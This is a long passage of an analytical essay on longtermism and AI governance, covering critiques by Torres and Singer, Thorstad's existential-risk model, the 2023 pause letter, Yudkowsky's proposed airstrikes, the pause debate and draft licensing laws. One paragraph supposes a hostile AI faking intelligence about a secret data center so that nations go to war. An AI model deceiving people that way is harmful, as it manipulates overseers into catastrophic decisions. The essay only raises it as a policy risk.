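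The deeper disagreement concerns people who never come to exist. Torres imagines Joey, who hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people a thousand years from now, and Suzy, who invents something that will prevent a million births then. If a life never begun is as great a loss as a life cut short, Joey and Suzy do equal damage. Torres notes that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to save his victims, given perfect knowledge, but thinks torturing Suzy would always be wrong. A reader who agrees about Suzy can still care about Joey's victims, who will be real people, and Torres says we should give equal weight to people whenever they live.

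Some long-termists reply that their argument works with smaller numbers. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield says that it doesn't require digital minds or space travel, since trillions of people could still live on Earth. He calls Bostrom's talk of minuscule risk reductions an early and very counterintuitive way of making the case. But Häggström's example still works with smaller numbers. Even with Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, which is more than the population of Germany.

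Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the same problem in a thread called *Phil Torres' article*. One thought, as Alexander later did, that the interests of future people and living people seldom conflict in practice. Another replied that, if so, either the practice doesn't follow from the theory, or the trade-offs exist and nobody admits them. The first writer seems right about ordinary philanthropy. But worldwide surveillance and airstrikes obviously harm living people, so their advocates can't assume that the two groups' interests coincide.

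### Singer's warning, and who gets to decide

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, took up Torres's warning in October 2021. In *The hinge of history*, Singer (2021) wrote that viewing everything in terms of existential risk can shrink other problems to almost nothing and provide a rationale for almost any act that improves the odds of survival. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by appealing to Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and that the Nazis did the same with their "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not suggest that any present proponent of these ideas would condone atrocities, but he added that Marx never contemplated a regime that would terrorize its people in his name either.

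Singer advises people who want to prevent extinction to choose means that also help present and near-future people, such as reducing poverty and improving education. The Prindle Institute (2022) uses his advice to answer the charge of fanaticism, arguing that more just societies with better values may be more able and willing to deal with later crises. But better education probably reduces the danger of an engineered pandemic less than work on pandemics does. Singer's advice also permits more than it seems to. It rules out bombing Germany, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 20 years can argue that a worldwide halt to AI development would help people alive today.

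In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp asked who should make such decisions. They argued that the study of existential risk had developed around a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, long-termism and the hope of transcending human limits through technology. Few people hold these views, but the views help determine which futures count as catastrophes. Torres gives the comic example of a world of contented green villages where everyone owns a kitten and nobody develops more advanced technology, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate how likely extinction is from their own views about why it would be bad, and to involve more of the public in judging risks and choosing responses.

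Cremer and Kemp questioned both the truth of the group's beliefs and its authority to act on them for everybody else. A small and unusual group may be right, and voters don't represent future generations either, but these points support only the group's beliefs, not its authority. A ban that an elected legislature passes after open debate largely meets their objection, while a pivotal act by one laboratory doesn't, even if the laboratory is right about the danger.

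The critics also doubted that the community would correct its own mistakes. Torres reported that three collaborators withdrew from joint work under pressure from long-termists. Several forum members said this didn't match their experience, and Balwit pointed out that long-termists invite critics to speak. In the journal Radical Philosophy, *The toxic ideology of longtermism* argues that the movement has succeeded because rich donors can support it without questioning the economic arrangements that made them rich.

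### Rights, moral uncertainty and the record of rule-breakers

The simplest answer to Häggström's example is that the people of Germany have a right not to be killed, and that rights limit what anyone may do to bring about good results. Mogensen's rejection of the Stakes Principle supports this answer. But many people who believe in rights would let a government override them to prevent a large enough disaster. If the exception begins at a million lives, an expected gain of 10 billion is far above the threshold.

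A defender of rights could make them absolute, or she could refuse to count people who would otherwise never exist when deciding whether the exception applies. The second option seems better, because saving an expected 8,000 living people comes nowhere near justifying 80 million deaths. But that option gives less protection against a policy meant to save living people from AI, because opponents would have to argue about whether its supporters are right about the danger.

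Balwit also appeals to moral uncertainty, on which Toby Ord and MacAskill, two of the leading long-termists, have written a book. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should be wary of acts that several plausible theories condemn. Whether this restrains them depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose the president gives total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of well-being, a 1 percent chance of being true. If he simply multiplies his 10 billion lives by that probability, he gets 100 million, which is still enough to favor the attack. Bostrom has suggested a better method, in which theories are represented like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to their probability, so a theory with 1 percent of the seats can't prevail just because it puts a larger number on what is at stake.

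People who break moral rules for a greater good also have a poor record, which gives even a strict utilitarian a reason to follow the rules. A president who thinks he has found a good argument for destroying a country is far more likely to be mistaken than right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why small probabilities make this problem worse. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the estimate is suspect when the argument is much more likely to be flawed than the event is to happen. Intelligence agencies are wrong far more often than once in a million cases, so the CIA's figure is not reliable enough for the president to act on.

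The same reasoning can count against complacency, since Ord and his colleagues applied it to estimates that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was safe. A rule justified by its good results has a weakness, because a leader who feels certain that his own case is the exception won't obey it.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

It is possible to value the future greatly without trying to maximize its expected value. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major long-termist donor, showed where maximizing can lead. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that anything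 is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. (A jury convicted him of fraud at FTX the following year.)

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of exchanges that most people would refuse, although it is surprisingly hard to find a principle that explains why. Nearly everyone would exchange a certainty of saving a million lives for a 99 percent chance of saving ten million. Suppose the exchange is repeated, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After about 1,830 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is 1 in 100 million, even though each exchange looked like an improvement.

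There are three possible responses, all unattractive. We can accept the final gamble. We can refuse one of the exchanges, and turn down a vastly larger prize because of a slightly higher risk. Or we can deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the starting point.

Some philosophers would treat probabilities below a small threshold as zero. This works badly for risks that people take repeatedly. The risk from a single drive without a seat belt might fall below the threshold even though a lifetime of such drives is dangerous, so the advice would depend on whether we consider the drives one at a time or together.

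Torres raises a further difficulty in *A Harmful Idea*. Some physicists have speculated that life could escape the end of this universe by moving to another. If there is any chance of that, the number of future people could be infinite, and so could the expected value of anything that might help them. If two actions both have infinite expected value, comparing those values can't show which to prefer. Expected-value reasoning then can't recommend any such action, so it can't support the bad advice in Häggström's example either.

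### Thorstad's model

David Thorstad grants the long-termist most of the moral premises and disputes the size of the numbers. He gives his basic model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Suppose that every century humanity survives has value *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

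*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk is 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is 0.8*v*/0.2 = 4*v*, or four times the value of one century, although Earth might stay habitable for ten million centuries.

If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is *f* × *v*. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 90 percent, and the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only *v*, because humanity would face the same danger in every later century.

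Long-termists often cite a high risk as a reason to give safety overwhelming priority. In Thorstad's model, a persistently high risk also shortens the future that safety would preserve. In Bostrom's cautious case, 10⁹ people are alive at a time, or about 10⁹ lives per century. Lowering a 20 percent risk by an absolute one in a million removes a fraction 5 × 10⁻⁶ of it, which is worth about 5,000 lives instead of 10 billion. Even the calculation therefore no longer justifies the president's action in Häggström's example.

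The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If the centuries grow steadily more valuable (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), halving this century's risk is worth 2.5*v*. If their value grows with the square of time, it is worth 22.5*v*. A policy that halved the risk in every century would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*, a gain of 5*v*. A long-termist therefore has a reason to prefer permanent protection to a temporary measure, if anyone could make the protection last. Even half the value of a century is a great deal of human life, so none of these gains is small in ordinary terms.

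Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes three criticisms of published estimates.

- **Cumulative risk.** Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a reduction in the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. The estimates that Bostrom reports for this century are 10 to 20 percent.
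- **Background risk.** Preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. An estimate of the value of preventing pandemics is too high if it assumes that the people saved will face no other serious danger.
- **Population.** Large estimates tend to assume that people will fill whatever space is available. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, and a richer humanity might choose to be much smaller.

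### The time of perils

Many long-termists deny that the risk will stay constant. They believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now and will later become very low. Parfit saw the next few centuries this way, and expected people to be safer once they could live on other planets. Others put their hopes in AI. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, as saying that other risks become much more manageable if we "really get AI right".

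The reply is mathematically sound, as the following figures show. They apply Thorstad's model to several patterns of risk.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.1% in every century | 999*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 20% for one century, then 0.1% | 800*v* | 100*v* |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 111*v* | 14*v* |
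| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.1% | 15*v* | 1.9*v* |

Thorstad answers that risk has to fall soon and very steeply, and that nobody has given strong reasons to expect both. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but asteroids are a small part of the danger, and settlements would be much less useful against a hostile AI that could follow people into space. He also doubts that growing wealth or wisdom will reduce risk fast enough.

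MacAskill, himself part of the movement, raises a related doubt in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He argues that, before considering the evidence, the present is very unlikely to be the most important time in history, and that the evidence isn't strong enough to overcome this. People's ability to influence events has also been growing, and he expects this to continue. His argument weakens the assumption that everything will be decided now, but it doesn't refute the time of perils hypothesis, because a century could be unusually dangerous without being the most important one.

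A long-termist can respond that she needs only a modest chance of being right. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk will fall to one in a million after this century. Halving this century's risk would then be worth 100,000*v* if she is right, and 1,000*v* in expectation. A 1 percent chance is not absurdly small, and Thorstad's model alone doesn't rule it out. But she could make the same argument with a one in a billion chance of a still safer future, and at some point she would be relying on the kind of gamble that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

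Long-termists who hope that AI will end the time of perils have a second reason, besides Bostrom's worry about stagnation, to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence. If safe superintelligence would lower the risk, a permanent ban would keep humanity in the dangerous period unless something else could bring lasting safety.

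## The pause letter and the call to shut everything down, 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most capable AI systems. Yudkowsky responded in TIME that a pause was not nearly enough.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies did not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

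Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols that made AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would oversee the work. Other AI research could continue, with more effort on making existing systems accurate and understandable. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They cited human cloning and experiments that make viruses more dangerous as precedents for holding back a technology.

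The pause letter made a mild proposal, which would have bound a handful of companies and specified no penalty. The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization. These all matter to people alive today, so the letter's argument does not depend on the premise about future generations.

The letter was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, which is too late for a rule about training. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. Many later proposals instead limit compute, the computation used to train or run an AI system, because an inspector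 can estimate it in advance from the number of processors and how long they will run.

More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, and more than 31,000 eventually did. No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, announced his own AI company that July. Some companies did pause training in 2026, but they were reacting to their own systems' behavior.

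The letter did make it easier to discuss the danger in public. At the end of May, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement giving the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no policy, so they could sign it while their companies continued to train AI models.

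### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major described the harms of large language models. The four did not welcome the citation, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published their reply on March 31.

They argued that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They attributed this focus to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI systems. They also thought exaggerating what these systems can do encourages people to trust them too much and shifts responsibility from the builders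 to the machines.

Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The letter also called for watermarks, audits and liability, and the four authors acknowledged some of the overlap. Their claim that it addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since propaganda was the first danger it raised. They described the institute's outlook correctly enough, but the letter didn't use that outlook as a premise or appeal to trillions of future people.

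Their point about who decides is harder to answer. The signatories said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, but then asked laboratories and experts to write the safety protocols. A disclosure law also helps people whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. But it wouldn't stop a company from building a system that could kill everyone, so the dispute depends on whether such a system is a realistic prospect. A government that thinks it might be can pass a disclosure law and also a law to stop companies from building one.

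### The TIME essay, measure by measure

Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the people who signed the letter and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He refused to sign because he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. In his TIME essay, he listed what he thought governments would have to do.

Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down every large GPU cluster and end all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely. Companies also run finished models for customers on these clusters, so the shutdown would interrupt existing services as well as new research. He considered an exception for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

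**Set a compute cap and keep lowering it.** The cap would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. It has to fall because training methods improve. Suppose it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a processor performs), and better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After ten years, a developer could build with

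10²⁵ / 2¹⁰ ≈ 10²² FLOP

what once took 10²⁵. One top processor of 2023, performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, could do that much in a little over nine months. At that point inspectors would have to worry about single machines as well as data centers. A real moratorium would probably slow the improvement, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from, but it wouldn't stop people from thinking.

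Tracking every GPU sold is more practical than it sounds, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The glass and metal in Bostrom's imaginary bomb would be much harder to control. The difficult part would be tracking the chips that companies had already sold.

Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown exempted no government or military, because he wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. The logic is sound, since no state would close its civilian clusters while a rival's army kept training AI models. But states guard military sites more closely than any others, so inspectors would have the least access to the sites that rivals suspected most.

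Under the call to shut everything down, countries in the agreement should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside it was building a GPU cluster. The proposal also held that they should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium.

Under this proposal, governments would state openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to prevent large training runs.

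Whether the last two measures depend on long-termism is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a strike carries a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the war would kill 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive. The strike then costs 500 million lives in expectation. If it is certain to stop a system that would kill everyone with probability *p*, it saves 8 billion × *p*, so it breaks even when

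*p* = 0.5 / 8 = 6.25 percent.

Yudkowsky considers extinction the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions, so his estimate is far above that figure. Someone who puts *p* at 1 percent should oppose the strike if only living people count. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the strike looks worthwhile even at the one-in-a-million odds in Häggström's example, as long as humanity would recover from the war. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore reach opposite conclusions about the strike depending on whether they accept the long-termist premise.

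The calculation also overstates the benefit of the strike, because it assumes that destroying one data center removes the danger for good. A nuclear war would delay AI development without ending it. Survivors might rebuild the industry in a more hostile world and associate AI safety with the people who had started the war.

### Yudkowsky's clarification

Many readers remembered only the airstrikes and the nuclear weapons. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that refused to stop. Others accused him of calling for violence.

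He replied in two notes, on March 30 and 31. In the first, he wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy the law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He had stated these harms openly so that opponents could argue that they were too great. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and did not endorse private attacks.

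In the second note he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also thought the allies should announce their intentions well in advance, because otherwise a country like Russia might build the data center, wrongly expecting them to back down. He blamed this kind of uncertainty for the start of both world wars.

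The notes rebut the two worst charges. Vice misreported the essay's position on nuclear threats, and a proposal for a treaty among states gives no support to individuals who attack AI companies or their staff, as someone attacked Altman's home in 2026. Vice's remaining objection was better. Neither China nor the United States would tolerate an airstrike on its own territory, so a conventional attack could still lead to nuclear war, whoever fired the first missile. Yudkowsky explicitly accepts this risk.

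Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force is less useful when the target is a country that never signed the treaty. A citizen who breaks a law lives under a government with a recognized right to enforce it, but treaties normally bind only their members. Yudkowsky conceded this and called such a strike extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter, so the example shows that states sometimes carry out such strikes and that other states may consider them illegal.

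Yudkowsky ended by saying he didn't expect anyone to adopt the plan and that he expected everyone to die. He wrote the essay as an advocate, but in the notes he described what survival would take if many people suddenly decided they wanted it. MIRI later drafted a treaty that supplied some of the missing procedure.

### The case against nuclear brinkmanship

A critic within effective altruism soon made a more careful case against threatening nuclear powers. He accepted that such threats might make sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky, but aimed his argument at people who thought the danger was real but far from certain.

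He began by reversing the roles in a scenario where China's leader decides AI is about to destroy the world and gives the United States six months to ban AI research before Chinese aircraft bomb Silicon Valley. The American government would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centers. China would then have to back down or start a war, and either way the danger from AI would be no smaller.

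In Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast, a large alliance would make the threat, after binding its own members to the same rule. The target would then find it less humiliating to back down, and the alliance's motive would be easier to believe. A strike might also succeed without a surrender, by destroying the cluster. But the example remains a serious problem for the scheme if the target is a nuclear power with many well-hidden sites, because the allies would have to strike repeatedly.

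The critic next argued that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending enormous sums on safety research, imposing sanctions, or cutting off a country's supply of chips. Cutting off chips is particularly promising because so few companies make GPUs, which also makes them easy to track. Defenders of the essay agreed that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and said the threat was meant to ensure that nobody built the cluster at all. Their position still requires an airstrike if a country already has its chips and ignores all other pressure.

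He also found the policy unjust to small countries. If Uganda trained an AI to find a cure for a local disease, foreigners would order it to stop, under a treaty it had never signed, and bomb it if it refused. He warned too that a hostile AI might exploit the policy by faking evidence of a secret cluster in a nuclear-armed state, so that humans would start a war. Ordinary intelligence failures could have the same result. American and British intelligence about Iraqi weapons was wrong in 2003, and the decision to bomb a data center would rest on the same kind of evidence.

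### The pause debate of September 2023

By September, the six months the letter had asked for were nearly over. The Effective Altruism Forum invited people who worried about AI to debate whether to campaign for a pause. The announcement of the *Debate series* (2023) listed eleven participants from MIRI, other research groups and one major AI laboratory, with Scott Alexander to write the conclusion. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Alexander reported that everyone involved considered AI dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether one was possible.

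Nora Belrose, who worked at EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases open language models, made the main case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She argued that because governments don't pause most new technologies, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to pause this one. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and expected a partial one to drive research underground or into countries with looser rules. She thought even a worldwide pause would be worse than none, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

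Belrose also expected a pause to damage alignment research. In her view, the field had done poorly before it had capable models to experiment on, and had produced misleading theories that nobody could test. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* she predicted another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy. Her concern applies only partly to the pause the letter proposed, because researchers could have continued to study GPT-4, which nobody understood well. But that research would have helped with stronger systems only to the extent that their dangerous behavior already appears in weaker ones.

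Some supporters answered that a national pause could serve as a stopgap until countries agreed on international rules. Belrose replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that calling a measure a stopgap doesn't make the later agreement more likely. Supporters would have to show that a national pause was worth having even if no agreement followed.

Holly Elmore, whom the organizers listed as an "AI pause advocate", wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, with a global pause on the most advanced AI until they could show that it was safe. She argued that people who believed in the danger should tell the public so rather than rely on quiet influence over companies and officials. She thought ordinary people didn't need technical training to object to a risk that others were imposing on them. A poll that spring gave her some encouragement, with 46 percent of Americans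 saying they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life. But people who were concerned didn't necessarily support a moratorium lasting decades, and the poll didn't ask them to weigh the drawbacks.

An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory took a position between these, recommending conditional pauses, in which developers would agree to stop if their systems showed specified dangerous abilities. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023), of MIRI, supported an agreement among countries and international corporations to pause large training runs. This proposal was close to Yudkowsky's plan but worded more diplomatically.

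### Pauses that never end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, then at the research organization Epoch AI, considered what would happen if campaigners won too long a pause. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date, though they might not be permanent.

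He feared that enforcement would have to become stricter over time. As chips got cheaper and training methods improved, more people would be able to break the rules, and only something like a world government with wide surveillance powers could stop all of them. The falling compute cap in Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the problem, since ten years of progress made the forbidden activity possible on a single processor. A moratorium could gradually lead to the sort of monitoring Bostrom described, although nobody had proposed it at the start.

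Barnett aimed this argument at indefinite pauses and considered a brief pause much harder to judge. One reply was that a campaign for a pause need not produce an indefinite one. Research could continue, and governments could permit particular uses of AI as experts found them safe. Jeffrey Heninger gave another reply in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, part of the collection *AI Pause Debate 2023* (2023). He pointed out that heavy regulation has held back individual technologies, such as nuclear power, without turning any country into a police state.

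Heninger's precedents are reassuring about moderate restrictions, which tolerate some violations. They are less reassuring if a single violation could kill everyone, because the authorities would then have to catch every offender. Barnett's objection is therefore stronger the more literally one takes Yudkowsky's warning.

### Hardware overhang

Belrose also warned that a pause could make AI progress more sudden. If companies can't use new chips for large training runs, the chips may accumulate, and whoever trains the first system after the pause can use all of them at once. People call this unused capacity a hardware overhang.

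Suppose the largest training run uses one unit of compute, and the hardware available for such a run triples each year. Without a pause, the largest runs would use 3, 9 and 27 units over the next three years, and researchers could study each system before the next one arrived. After a three-year pause, the first run could jump from 1 unit to 27. If better training methods also doubled the value of each unit every year, that run would be equivalent to 27 × 8 = 216 of the original units.

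| What happens over three years (hardware only) | Size of each increase in the largest run |
|---|---|
| No pause | 3 times, once a year |
| Pause, while hardware still triples each year | 27 times, all at once |
| Pause, while hardware grows by 40 percent a year | 2.7 times, all at once |
| Pause, followed by a cap that rises each year | 3 times, once a year, starting later |

One reply, shown in the third row, is that companies buy AI chips because they expect to use them, so a pause they expected to last would reduce sales and discourage new factories. If hardware grew by only 40 percent a year, the jump after three years would be 1.4³, or about 2.7 times, slightly less than a normal year's increase. This reply is weaker if companies keep buying chips to run existing models or expect the pause to end soon.

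The fourth row gives another. A government that can enforce a pause can also end it by raising the compute cap in steps and requiring tests at each one. But the companies with the most idle chips would press hard for a quick return to full speed, and if the government yielded, it would cause the jump that the steps were meant to prevent.

In the example, the 27-unit system arrives at the end of the third year with or without the pause. With the pause, people lose the experience of living with the 3-unit and 9-unit systems but gain three years of work on safety before anything stronger than the 1-unit system exists. Belrose values the lost experience highly because she thinks alignment advances by experiment. Yudkowsky, who thinks the first serious mistake will be the last, values it much less.

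The size of the overhang depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Under the same assumptions, the letter's six months would have allowed an increase by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so the objection is weak against the letter and much stronger against a halt of many years. Yudkowsky's plan partly avoids the problem by closing the clusters and tracking the chips, which would leave law-abiding companies with little idle hardware. But it would give a large advantage to anyone who kept a cluster secret.

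## Draft laws, lobbying and the charge of concentrated power, 2023 to 2024

While effective altruists argued about a pause, politicians in Washington were considering licenses for companies that build advanced AI. Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt them, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included them in a legislative framework in 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist, said that April that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. Two far more detailed documents appeared in 2024.

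### The Gladstone report

The US State Department commissioned the first of them in November 2022, under a $250,000 contract with Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) drew on conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and company staff. They recommended export controls and other interim safeguards, better preparation for emergencies, more safety research, a federal agency with the power to license AI development, and finally a treaty, with an international agency to verify compliance. They state on the first page that the views are not those of the US government.

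Time's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* (2024) described Gladstone's most drastic recommendations. Congress should make it illegal to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute. The new agency would set the cap, which Gladstone suggested could be just above the level used for GPT-4. The largest developers would also need permission to train and deploy models above a second, lower threshold. The authorities should also "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, possibly with jail for offenders.

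The agency could raise the cap as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. If Congress had adopted the example and the agency had never raised the cap, most of the leading models released since would probably be illegal.

Harris and colleagues measured the strictness of their controls by "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a state-of-the-art model from scratch. Their example aimed at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the number of top 2023 processors needed is

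2 × 10²⁵ / (4.7 × 10⁷ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,060.

To keep the breakout time at 18 months, the government would have to stop anyone without a license from gathering more than about a thousand such chips. Like Yudkowsky's compute cap, that limit would have to fall as training methods improved. Gladstone saw this problem and suggested that the agency might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this could hurt American companies and prove unworkable. Such a rule would apply to any university group that found a more efficient training method, as well as to the big companies.

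Greg Allen, a policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training cap without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on open weights would send developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that publishing weights is irreversible and that anyone who has them can cheaply remove the model's safety training. The computer scientist David Bader found "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

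The government soon moved away from Gladstone's position on open models. The Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended in 2024 that officials collect evidence before restricting such models. The White House went further in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), telling agencies to create a supportive environment for open models.

### A model bill with prison terms

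The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) turned Gladstone's proposal for a licensing agency into a draft law. The Center, a small advocacy group in Washington, published it as model legislation in the hope that a member of Congress would introduce it, though none had at the time.

The bill sorts AI systems into tiers. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP starts out as "low-concern" and faces no restrictions. Above that figure, developers must register their plans, test the system every month, and stop training if it scores 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks. "High-concern" systems, which have a dangerous capability or are near the frontier, need permits. The bill leaves the agency to define a further tier of extremely high concern.

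A thousand of the processors in the earlier example could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the registration rule would have applied to many companies besides the leading ones. The Future of Life Institute (2023) had suggested a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, for systems that could do major harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the fear of extinction and supported most of the bill's aims, went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He counted four permits, for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would decide each application within 60 days, partly on the applicant's reputation and resources. A rejected company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Anyone who knowingly trained a system after a refusal, or defied an emergency order, could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Training without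 applying would bring at most a year, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this rewards people who never apply.

Under the bill, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress could extend it. During an emergency, the government could seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The bill therefore gave the government the legal power to impose the pause that the 2023 letter had asked governments for.

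In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called these powers dictatorial. He objected that the head of the agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority, that selling a single listed chip without the right form would be a crime, and that the agency could tighten its rules easily but would struggle to loosen them. The agency would also be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose more.

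Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, and that the bill exempts harmless systems such as weather models. Mowshowitz's account suggests a light burden rather than a full exemption, since the developer of a weather model could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

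Green-Lowe was less convincing about open models. He noted that their developers would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But the criteria for deployment include plans to trace a system, monitor its use and shut it down, and nobody can do these things after publishing the weights. Mowshowitz concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal if the criteria mean anything. He thought this ban was right but should have been explicit in the bill.

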